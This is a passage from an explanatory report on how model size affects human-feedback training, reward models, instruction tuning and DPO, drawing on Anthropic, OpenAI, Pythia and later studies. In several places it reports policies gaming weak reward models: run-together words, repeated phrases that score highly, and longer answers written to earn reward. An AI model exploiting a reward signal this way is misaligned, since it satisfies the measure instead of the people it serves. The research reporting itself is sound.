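A direct way to test the capability account is to train models of several sizes in the same way and compare their gains. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the same seven models as Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The 810-million-parameter model is nearly the same size as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2019.

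Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

Anthropic used a long prompt of example conversations instead of paying people to write demonstrations. It recorded what the untuned 52-billion-parameter model predicted with this prompt, then trained models of every size to make the same predictions without it. PPO training started from these "context-distilled" models.

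Anthropic was also less strict about labels than OpenAI. It chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

### Where the alignment tax became a gain

Bai and colleagues measured how human-feedback training affected other abilities by averaging scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. With no worked examples in the prompt (a zero-shot test), the training lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the two largest, which improved on every test except one of trivia. With worked examples, the two largest models' average was about the same before and after training.

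The researchers put the boundary at about 10 billion parameters, but they had no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so it could be anywhere between those sizes. They concluded that researchers may have needed models near the state of the art to learn the right lesson. A team with only the smaller models could reasonably have concluded that human feedback makes a model less capable.

The result with worked examples suggests that the training added little new ability. It mostly got the large models to do without examples some of what they could already do with them. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, training closed a little less than half the gap between their scores without examples and with them.

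Programming followed the same pattern. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, training on human feedback hurt small models and modestly helped large ones, although the feedback contained hardly any code. Adding a few example conversations to the prompt of the untuned 52-billion-parameter code model helped slightly more than the training did.

A prompt alone, without human feedback or reinforcement learning, can produce much the same pattern. When Askell and colleagues put 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in front of programming problems, the small models did worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Part of the tax may therefore come from small models' trouble with the assistant format. The tax also depends on the task. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt.

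Engineering also affects the alignment tax. OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction into PPO, and its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT stayed within a few points of the untuned model on most benchmarks. Anthropic left this step out. The two companies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the boundary at 10 billion parameters probably comes from Anthropic's training method rather than from human-feedback training in general.

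### Small models still became better assistants

The tax concerns tasks the models weren't being trained for. To measure how good they were as assistants, crowdworkers compared their replies, and Anthropic converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If models A and B have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the probability that a crowdworker prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

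Bai and colleagues plotted scores against model size, and the lines for the models before and after human-feedback training were roughly parallel, so feedback added a similar number of points at different sizes. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues also remark that models more than fifty times smaller than their largest, which in their series must mean those with 810 million parameters or fewer, could learn and improve.

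This is strong evidence against the idea that a model of GPT-2's size can't benefit from feedback on open-ended requests. But the experiment differs somewhat from the 2019 project in that Anthropic's small models had trained on 400 billion tokens, including books and code, and had then learned to imitate the predictions of a much larger model. The 810-million-parameter model was therefore probably more capable than GPT-2 before any feedback. A model can also improve a lot with feedback and still be a poor assistant.

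The training curves point the same way. During most of a run, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A short argument explains why. If training changes the policy by a small amount $\delta$, the reward should change in proportion to $\delta$, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. For a model of size $N$, this gives

$$r \approx r_0(N)+s\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

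where $r_0(N)$ is the reward before training and $s$ is the slope. When all the policies learned from the same reward model, their slopes were about equal. On this evidence, a larger policy has a head start from pretraining but doesn't gain more from a given amount of change. Bai and colleagues speculate that a policy still on this line is concentrating on behaviour it already had, as the capability account would predict, and not learning new skills. The smaller policies' curves were less stable, however, and the researchers had to cut some runs short.

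The size of the reward model made more of a difference. In one set of runs, every policy learned from a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy learned from a reward model of its own size, and the small policies eventually scored poorly on a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model. That model may give higher scores to policies trained with a reward model of the same size. Still, the comparison suggests that using a small reward model may hurt results more than using a small policy.

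### How much data a larger reward model is worth

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project allows a rough estimate of how many extra labels could have made up for GPT-2's small size. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models gained about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy from each doubling of model size and about 1.1 from each doubling of the training data, which ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons.

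Going from GPT-2's 774 million parameters to the 6.7 billion of the larger 2020 model takes

$$\log_2\frac{6.7}{0.774}\approx 3.1$$

doublings, worth about $3.1\times1.8\approx5.6$ points. Getting 5.6 points from data alone takes $5.6/1.1\approx5.1$ doublings, or about 34 times as many comparisons. The 2020 project had 64,832, so a reward model of GPT-2's size would have needed about 2.2 million to match the larger one. At this exchange rate, a better base model looks like the more practical choice.

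OpenAI measured the effect of more comparisons over an eightfold range, and the estimate extends that range by another factor of 34. Gains may well shrink as comparisons are added. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best-fitting curve for performance rises with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of preference data, so each doubling adds less than the one before. If reward-model accuracy followed that curve and matched OpenAI's average gain over the measured range, GPT-2 would need more than 3.5 million comparisons. The same type of curve fitted best for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with no sign of a threshold between those sizes. But the paper's experiments used error-free artificial preferences and didn't train a policy.

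Disagreement among labelers also limits how accurate a reward model can be. On news articles, labelers matched each other's choices 66.9% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched their choices 66.5% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 62.4%. A smaller model's accuracy might level off below the larger one's, however many labels it had.

The exchange rate also changes from one dataset to another. For its helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic fitted this formula:

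$$\text{accuracy}\approx0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ is the number of comparisons. Here data counts for more than size. The same step from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is worth only

$$\left(\frac{6.7}{0.774}\right)^{0.007/0.015}\approx2.7$$

times the data, or about 180,000 comparisons if the starting point is again 64,832. A company could easily collect that many. Anthropic had first trained its reward models on public preference data, which may account for some of the difference. With one estimate at 34 and the other at 2.7, neither is a reliable guide to what GPT-2 needed.

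Anthropic also trained reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, but the formula didn't fit those results. Bai and colleagues saw a fairly sharp change between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. GPT-2 and the 2020 models are in or near that range, so this may be a real threshold for judging summaries. The researchers suggested another possible reason, which is that a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. They didn't test either explanation.

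Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a reward model can detect. In 2019, GPT-2's paraphrased summaries often confused who did what. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on human-written summaries and altered copies in which the people had swapped roles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the correct version higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 97.2%. With good labels, a reward model less than twice GPT-2's size could usually detect this kind of error. This supports the engineering account, although a deliberate swap in a well-written summary may be easier to detect than the errors a policy makes on its own.

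### When judging works better than imitation

Model size also affects whether preference data is a better use of money than examples for the model to imitate. Askell and colleagues compared the two approaches by how well they ranked answers. A reward model ranks answers by the score it gives them, while a model trained by imitation ranks them by the probability it assigns to each.

Reward models trained on comparisons ranked answers much better than models trained on demonstrations when the task had many degrees of quality, such as writing summaries, and their lead often grew with model size. The two kinds of model performed about the same on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as judging whether code passes its tests. Most human feedback is about degrees of quality, so a project with small models would have seen less reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations.

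Askell and colleagues also tried to need fewer labels by first training reward models on votes and edits from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. When they then trained on only 500 comparisons from the final task, the earlier training clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. The technique was good engineering, but its benefit depended on the model's capability, and a team using GPT-2 would probably have found it useless.

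### Learning from written feedback

Learning from written feedback requires a model to understand a criticism and act on it, whereas learning from comparisons only requires it to produce answers for someone else to judge. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested this ability in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using sentences that contained up to ten offensive words. They told each model to remove up to three particular words and counted only an exact match with the target sentence as a success.

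| Estimated size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | GPT-3's accuracy per step, if a success takes ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% | 64% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% | 78% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% | 91% |

The model sizes are outside estimates. The last column is only an illustration and assumes ten independent steps, each with the same chance of success. On that assumption, ability rises much more steadily than the success rate, though it still shows no real progress between the two smallest models. The strict scoring therefore explains part of the apparent jump.

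InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 at the two larger sizes, so human-feedback training hadn't supplied the missing ability. In 2022, only the largest model was a realistic choice for training on written criticism. In Christiano's experience, debate also needed far larger models than comparisons did.

A model that large could improve with little feedback. Scheurer and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT summarize 100 Reddit posts, wrote feedback on each summary, and had the model write 20 revisions of each. They kept the revision closest in meaning to the feedback and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. Evaluators preferred the tuned model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 19% for untuned GPT-3 and 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure is uncertain by 4 or 5 percentage points because there were only 100 test posts.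 The human effort also went beyond the 100 pieces of feedback, because InstructGPT had already learned from many thousands of comparisons.

### Larger policies and reward models since 2024

More recent work suggests that the benefit doesn't keep growing as the policy gets larger. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters using the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, science and programming tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

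A larger policy has less room to improve on such tests, and a fixed reward model may be too weak to help it much. Hou and colleagues suspected that inaccurate reward models were limiting the method. They trained those models partly on answers marked right or wrong, so the results aren't purely about human preferences. Because even the smallest policy had 9 billion parameters and came from a much later generation than GPT-2, the experiment can't identify a minimum size. But it is evidence against the assumption that a stronger base model always gains more.

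A larger reward model helped on some tasks. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before reinforcement learning, 52.3 after training with a reward model of its own size, and 53.5 after training with a larger one. The smaller reward model gave better results on AlignBench, which measures how well answers suit Chinese-speaking users. The researchers thought the larger one might have learned the noise in people's preferences.

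At the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, compared reward models of four sizes trained on the same kind of preference data, a collection of 82,000 pairs. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, they scored as follows:

| Reward model size | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
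| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The scores rose gradually, by about 0.9 points per doubling of model size, but the effects on training were larger than you would expect from the scores. The 7-billion-parameter reward model was influenced more by style, and the policy learned to earn reward by writing longer answers. With the largest reward model, answer length was much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

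Engineering made up for some of the smaller reward model's weakness. Wang and colleagues changed how they averaged the training loss and limited extreme rewards, which extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The policy's score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was already stable. That policy scored 91.0 without these changes or a KL penalty, and 90.0 with them.

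In this case engineering partly substituted for capability, whereas in Askell and colleagues' experiment with 500 comparisons it worked only with models that were already capable. The difference seems to depend on what the engineering does. Techniques that prevent a training run from collapsing are most useful when the reward model is weak, while a technique that relies on transferring knowledge from one kind of data to another needs a model that can make the transfer.

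### Whether the comparisons are fair to small models

Even when every model size is trained with the same recipe, the comparison may be unfair because the recipe may suit some sizes better. In Anthropic's study, almost all the replies that crowdworkers judged came from 52-billion-parameter models. The reward models were therefore trained on little text of the kind small policies produce, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the small models' losses.

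They also used the same PPO settings for all sizes, except for a learning rate tied to the pretraining learning rate. Small models were generally harder to stabilise, and they left the 3-billion-parameter code model out of the results because they couldn't get a stable run. Reusing each batch several times made training steadier, but the main comparison of sizes used each batch only once. Better settings might well have reduced the tax on small models.

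Larger models may also be less sensitive to poor training settings. When Anthropic gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training its reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. Some of the advantage larger models show under a fixed recipe could therefore come from being hurt less by careless engineering.

The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI tuned its smaller InstructGPT models more thoroughly than the largest, and Anthropic's small policies benefited from first imitating a 52-billion-parameter model. Researchers also can't assume that settings found at one size will suit another. Some methods predict good pretraining settings from small models, but *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) points out that direct preference optimization differs from pretraining because it starts from a fine-tuned model and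 adds settings of its own. A fairer experiment would tune each size separately and collect comparisons of each model's own answers, but it would cost much more and would no longer hold the recipe strictly fixed.

The choice of measure matters as much. Anthropic's multiple-choice tests listed the possible answers in the question, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. On some tests this made scores rise sharply at a certain size, and Bai and colleagues call the impression of a sudden change "arguably misleading". Training from human feedback can also go from lowering scores to raising them without a sudden change, because its effect can increase smoothly with model size and pass through zero.

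Win rates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human feedback adds 150 Elo points to both a small model and a large one. If the small model starts 600 points behind a fixed rival and the large one starts level with it, the small model's win rate rises from 3% to 7% and the large model's from 50% to 70%. The same gain would look like a failure in the small model and a breakthrough in the large one. The 2019 and 2022 projects could therefore have looked as different as they did even if feedback had improved both models by the same amount.

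Human evaluations can also make larger models seem no better than smaller ones. When Askell and colleagues compared models that had been prompted but not trained on human feedback, Elo scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the similar scores on the crowdworkers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

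Thresholds are still real for the people who use a model, even when it improves smoothly. Someone who wants three words removed from a sentence needs the whole edit to be right. If the edit takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 78% of the time, it will fail more than nine times in ten.

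## Experiments that improve the training of small, weak models

If engineering held GPT-2 back, small models should perform much better when researchers improve only the training. There is no published rerun of GPT-2 itself, so the closest experiments apply later methods and data to open models that resemble OpenAI's early ones, or to models even smaller than GPT-2.

### OpenAI's summarizer, rebuilt on open models

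In 2024, Huang and colleagues repeated OpenAI's 2020 summarization project with Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They trained versions with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that OpenAI had released. EleutherAI had trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 and its 2020 summarizers. The labels were also the same, so mainly the code and settings differed, which makes this a fairly clean test of their effect.

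OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage. Huang and colleagues used one rate for all stages and sizes, and trained each size four times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made during training). GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

Win rates rose with size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models both beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The paper doesn't claim this for its 1-billion-parameter model, and two of that model's runs won less than 20% of comparisons. In those runs, the policy had learned to join words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The two policies were about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model. With $\beta=0.05$, their penalties were about 2.5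 and 4.25 points, yet their reward after the penalty was still higher than that of the other runs.

A weak reward model probably made this possible. The 1-billion-parameter reward model matched labelers' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% and 68.9% for the two larger models. On one batch of comparisons it was right only 50.8% of the time, about chance, while the largest model was right 65.3% of the time.

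The paper also breaks down accuracy by labelers' ratings on a nine-point scale, which apparently ran from a clear preference for one summary to a clear preference for the other. At the two ends of the scale, the smallest reward model was right 69% of the time and the largest 77% to 80%. Near the middle, all three sizes were right 56% to 59% of the time. A larger reward model therefore helped most when labelers saw a clear difference, and hardly at all when they saw little difference.

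Another measure suggests a threshold in reward model size. The two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77% of comparisons, but the smallest agreed on only about 40%. However, the smallest agreed with people more often than not, so a figure below 50% is strange and may come from a measurement error.

The failed runs might have succeeded with better settings. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model was only slightly larger and worked well after OpenAI had tuned its learning rates. A stronger KL penalty might also have helped, or a larger reward model like the one OpenAI later used for the smallest InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues chose the same settings for every model size, so their main experiments don't measure how much a small model would gain from settings tuned for it.

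### Details that can break training

Huang and colleagues' paper lists 25 implementation details, several of which concern how a summary ends. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space after it. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate token for the filler.

The reward model also learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker. If a summary has no end marker within 53 tokens, the code replaces its score with a fixed −1. This keeps meaningless scores out of training and discourages long summaries.

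Huang and colleagues also disabled dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability of each token before and after an update, and with dropout on, the two probabilities differ even when nothing has been updated.

Most of the evidence for these details is reasoning about what would go wrong without them. The paper reports a direct test of only one detail in PPO, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch. This step lowered the win rate and made summaries shorter, but it made little difference among summaries of similar length. We therefore can't rank the details by importance from these experiments.

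Huang and colleagues also compared the base model's choice of each token with the tuned model's. The choices mostly matched, and the differences were concentrated at the beginning and end of the summary. The researchers took this as a sign that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining. But the comparison favors the base model, which is given the tuned model's summary so far and only has to choose the next token. When the 1-billion-parameter base model had to write its own summary of a post by someone who had fallen for a friend, it gave circular relationship advice instead.

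### The 2019 code, run again

When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code a year earlier, they could match the results on the style tasks only after finding an obscure difference between two software libraries' versions of Adam, a standard algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. One version takes much larger steps early in training. After the first two rounds of updates, it had moved the policy about six times as far from its starting point as the other version had, measured by approximate KL divergence.

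The difference hardly affected the smallest GPT-2, but it did affect GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters. In one run, the divergence from the starting model reached 17.5, although the target was 6. Here the more capable model needed more careful engineering, the reverse of what Anthropic's results on training settings suggested.

The researchers gave up on reproducing the 2019 summarizer. Each run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, and training was "brittle". The reward went up, but the model did not learn to copy from the source text as OpenAI's model had. In samples that Huang and colleagues published, the policy responded to an expectant parent's post about deleting relatives from social media by repeating "We're dating now" many times. That output scored 2.09, while a sensible sentence about a trading card scored −0.48.

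Another problem was that an unrelated news story followed the text about the card. The 2019 code kept generating text after the end marker, and the reward model read that text too. OpenAI's 2020 code cut the text off at the marker, which gave the later summarizers an advantage unrelated to their size. The failed rerun isn't good evidence about GPT-2's limits, because part of OpenAI's original data had been lost and the researchers had to use substitutes.

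### Reinforcement learning on very small models

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used PPO on five models with 70 to 410 million parameters, all smaller than the GPT-2 of 2019. Three were Pythia models and two were from SmolLM2, a newer family of small models. They trained each model separately on simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles and Wikipedia text, for 15 combinations of model and dataset.

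The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They found three faults:

- Some software silently froze the adapter too. Training appeared to run normally, but the policy never changed. The remedy was to merge the supervised adapter into the model and attach a new one before starting PPO.
- In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, the probability ratios that PPO uses could exceed a million in the first few steps. The cause was bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing few digits. The remedy was to use ordinary 32-bit numbers.
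- Extreme rewards could push the policy into writing nonsense. The remedy was to rescale and cap the rewards, skip batches with very large probability ratios, and restore the last good copy of the parameters if any of them became invalid.

The second fault can distort the ratio of two probabilities, which PPO computes by subtracting their logarithms. In bfloat16, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so rounding can change a whole answer's log-probability of about −300 by as much as 1. The difference between two such log-probabilities can then be off by as much as 2, which changes the ratio by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

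Haque and colleagues tested the remedies on the smallest model with the children's stories. Without the remedies, the model either didn't change or crashed in the first small batch of updates. With them, it completed all 250 steps but did not improve. Its average reward was 0.08 points lower than before, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Does fluency predict who gains?

To explain which models improved, Haque and colleagues proposed a rule based on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

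$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The rule is that PPO helps only if the supervised model's perplexity is below about 20 and the reward model gives a useful signal. According to the paper, these conditions matter, and the number of parameters doesn't.

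The table gives each supervised model's perplexity, followed by the change in reward after PPO. Bold marks changes that are statistically significant.

| Model | Children's stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 51.4: −0.08 | 70.3: −0.19 | 115.1: −0.06 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 7.0: +0.23 | 18.8: −0.19 | 24.4: +0.02 |
| Pythia, 160M | 13.5: +0.24 | 29.4: −0.20 | 53.5: +0.04 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 5.3: **+0.72** | 12.7: 0.00 | 16.7: **+0.27** |
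| Pythia, 410M | 6.5: **+1.36** | 16.2: −0.26 | 25.4: **−1.04** |

Only three of the 15 combinations gained significantly. All three had a perplexity below 20, as the rule requires, but so did five others that did not gain significantly, so low perplexity is not enough to produce a significant gain. The link between low perplexity and the gains may also be due to chance. If the three gains had fallen at random among the 15 combinations, all three would have been below 20 about 12% of the time.

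Model size fits the results at least as well. All three gains came from the two largest models, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. On the children's stories, the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 and the 410-million-parameter Pythia were about equally fluent, but by the paper's estimate, PPO's answers would beat the supervised model's 53% of the time for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. The larger models also had larger adapters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

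The choice of text also mattered. None of the five models improved on news, although three had a perplexity below 20. Four improved at least a little on the children's stories, which are easy to predict. The rule doesn't distinguish between low perplexity because the model is good and low perplexity because the text is simple.

The reward was also a poor substitute for human judgement. The researchers made the preference pairs automatically, using a passage as the good answer and producing a bad one by cutting it off halfway, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with text from another passage. The reward model could learn from these pairs to recognise broken text, but not to predict which of two sound answers a person would prefer.

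The same reward model then scored the results. By that standard, Huang and colleagues' two failed runs, which produced run-together words, would have counted as successes. The intervals used in the significance tests reflect variation across prompts in a single run, so they don't show what would happen if the training were repeated. Each policy learned from only 8,000 answers (250 steps of 32), compared with a million in the Pythia summarization runs. Longer training might have produced larger gains, or more exploitation of the reward model.

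The study shows that PPO can run stably on models much smaller than GPT-2, but it gives little evidence about whether people would like the models' outputs.

### Better data for small reward models

Data work has had clearer success with reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Skywork collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small share. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have code run before judging it, and they could consult language models but had to decide themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. The team prioritized the kinds of pairs that its current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team filtered the rest automatically.

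The paper measures how much the rules for human checking mattered. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Training on human annotations raised this to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to each request needed, and 74.2 when they had the full rules and tools. The three tests used different pairs, which could explain a difference of up to 0.6 points, but the last gain is much larger.

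OpenAI made a similar change between 2019 and 2020, when it began training its labelers and giving them feedback, but it never measured the effect separately. Liu and colleagues also found that more data could not replace careful checking, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

They trained reward models of several sizes on the 26 million pairs. The table compares those built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

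| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Misleading style | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| 1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| 4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| 8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Earlier 70B | 73.8 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 | 86.2 |

On average, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat one about 40 times its size. Even the smallest model, which has fewer parameters than GPT-2 (2019), came within 3 points of that much larger model. But the small models were much worse at judging facts. They also did badly on ties, which are questions with several equally good answers. A model should score these answers about the same, and above the wrong ones. Data narrowed the gap far more on questions about style and following instructions than on questions that require knowledge or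 fine distinctions.

The small models also showed limits when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of many answers. Choosing from more answers improved the results in every case except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult science questions.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of ability here too. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family on the same pairs, and it averaged 85.8, 6.5 points more than the Qwen3 model of the same size. That gap is larger than the one between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter result also doesn't show what GPT-2 could have done with good data, because Qwen3 is a 2025 model with far more pretraining. Capable language models also did most of the labeling, so a team in 2019 could have copied the rules for human checkers but not the rest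 of the process.

Smaller models can do well if their task is narrow enough. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) used ModernBERT, a 400-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. The prompt contained a request and two answers, and the model had to fill in the number of the better answer. On RewardBench, a version specialised in reasoning chose correctly 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A version specialised in safety reached 89.3%, compared with 92.8% for the larger model.

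Conversation was harder for the small model, whose specialised version scored 78.8% against the large model's 89.7%. Some extra training on conversations raised the small model's score to 83.9%. When Pan trained one small model on all three areas, its scores fell to 71.0% on conversation and 76.7% on reasoning. A general assistant needs a reward model that covers everything, and the small model was weakest when trained to do that.

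Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't equivalent, because the small models were given both answers together, while the standard test scores each answer separately. This design also makes the small models harder to use in PPO, which needs a score for a single answer.

### A threshold in instruction tuning that moved

Supervised training on instructions also once appeared to work only above a certain model size. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained models of five sizes on about 40 tasks from Google's FLAN collection and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The training clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion.

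The researchers suggested that learning the 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model would have room left to learn to follow instructions in general. Anthropic later found a similar boundary for the alignment tax. A reader in 2021 could easily have concluded that instruction tuning needed a model with well over 8 billion parameters.

About a year later, Google released Flan-T5 in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters (*Transformer models*, 2023). The largest scored 55.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, according to *LLaMA* (2023). Meta's OPT, with 30 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, scored 26.1, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

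In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) examined what had changed by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the 2021 data, the 2022 data, and the 2022 data with one component removed at a time.

| Training data | MMLU, no worked examples in the prompt | MMLU, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 collection | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 |
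| Without prompts that contain worked examples | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| 2021 collection | 41.4 | 34.8 |

A reversed task swaps the question and the answer. For example, the model has to write a positive film review instead of judging whether a review is positive. When the prompt had no worked examples, removing these tasks lowered performance almost as much as going back to the 2021 data. The 2022 collection was also much larger, with 1,836 tasks.

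The capacity explanation fits these results poorly. As Longpre and colleagues increased the number of tasks to 1,836, scores on unseen tests kept rising for every model size except the smallest, which had 80 million parameters. If 40 tasks had used up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,836 tasks should have exceeded the capacity of one with 250 million.

Better data can't be the whole explanation either. Even with the 2021 collection, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 41.4 on MMLU, well above chance, although Wei and colleagues had found that such training harmed an 8-billion-parameter model. The two models differ in design, since T5 has a separate part for reading the input, while Google's 2021 models, like GPT-2, handle input and output in a single network. The studies also used different tests and comparisons. Wei and colleagues compared each model with its untuned version,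 whereas Longpre and colleagues mostly compared one collection with another.

Small GPT-type models can also benefit. *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (2024) reports an average gain of 30.3 points on a 100-point scale for Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. But the training data was written for the same tasks as the test, which made the test easier than FLAN's, where the kinds of task were not seen in training. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving as the researchers increased its training set from 10,000 to 50,000 carefully selected instructions.

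MetaICL, an early project included in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, trained the version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters on worked examples from more than 100 tasks. As in other projects of the time, a wider variety of tasks helped. GPT-2 could therefore learn a general skill from varied training data. The 2019 project on human feedback never tried to teach it one, and instead trained each model on a single narrow task. But MetaICL gave the model correct answers to imitate, so it avoided the hardest parts of human-feedback training, which are finding good answers and telling them from bad ones.

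Some of the old pattern remains in extremely small models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) applied instruction tuning to models trained on about as much language as a child encounters. The tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear when they were tested without that further training. The researchers suspected that learning to converse and answer questions had made the models lose some of their general knowledge of language, much as Wei and colleagues had suggested for models with billions of parameters.

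## Direct preference optimization and the small chat models since 2023

PPO gave teams with small models a lot of trouble, from adapters that silently froze to summaries made of run-together words. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without PPO and can run in an afternoon. Within months, a chat model with 7 billion parameters trained this way outscored one with 70 billion on a popular test. If PPO had been holding small models back, removing it should have made a large difference.

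### Turning the policy into its own reward model

The derivation starts from the best policy that reinforcement learning can reach, which is the starting model re-weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Taking the logarithm of that formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

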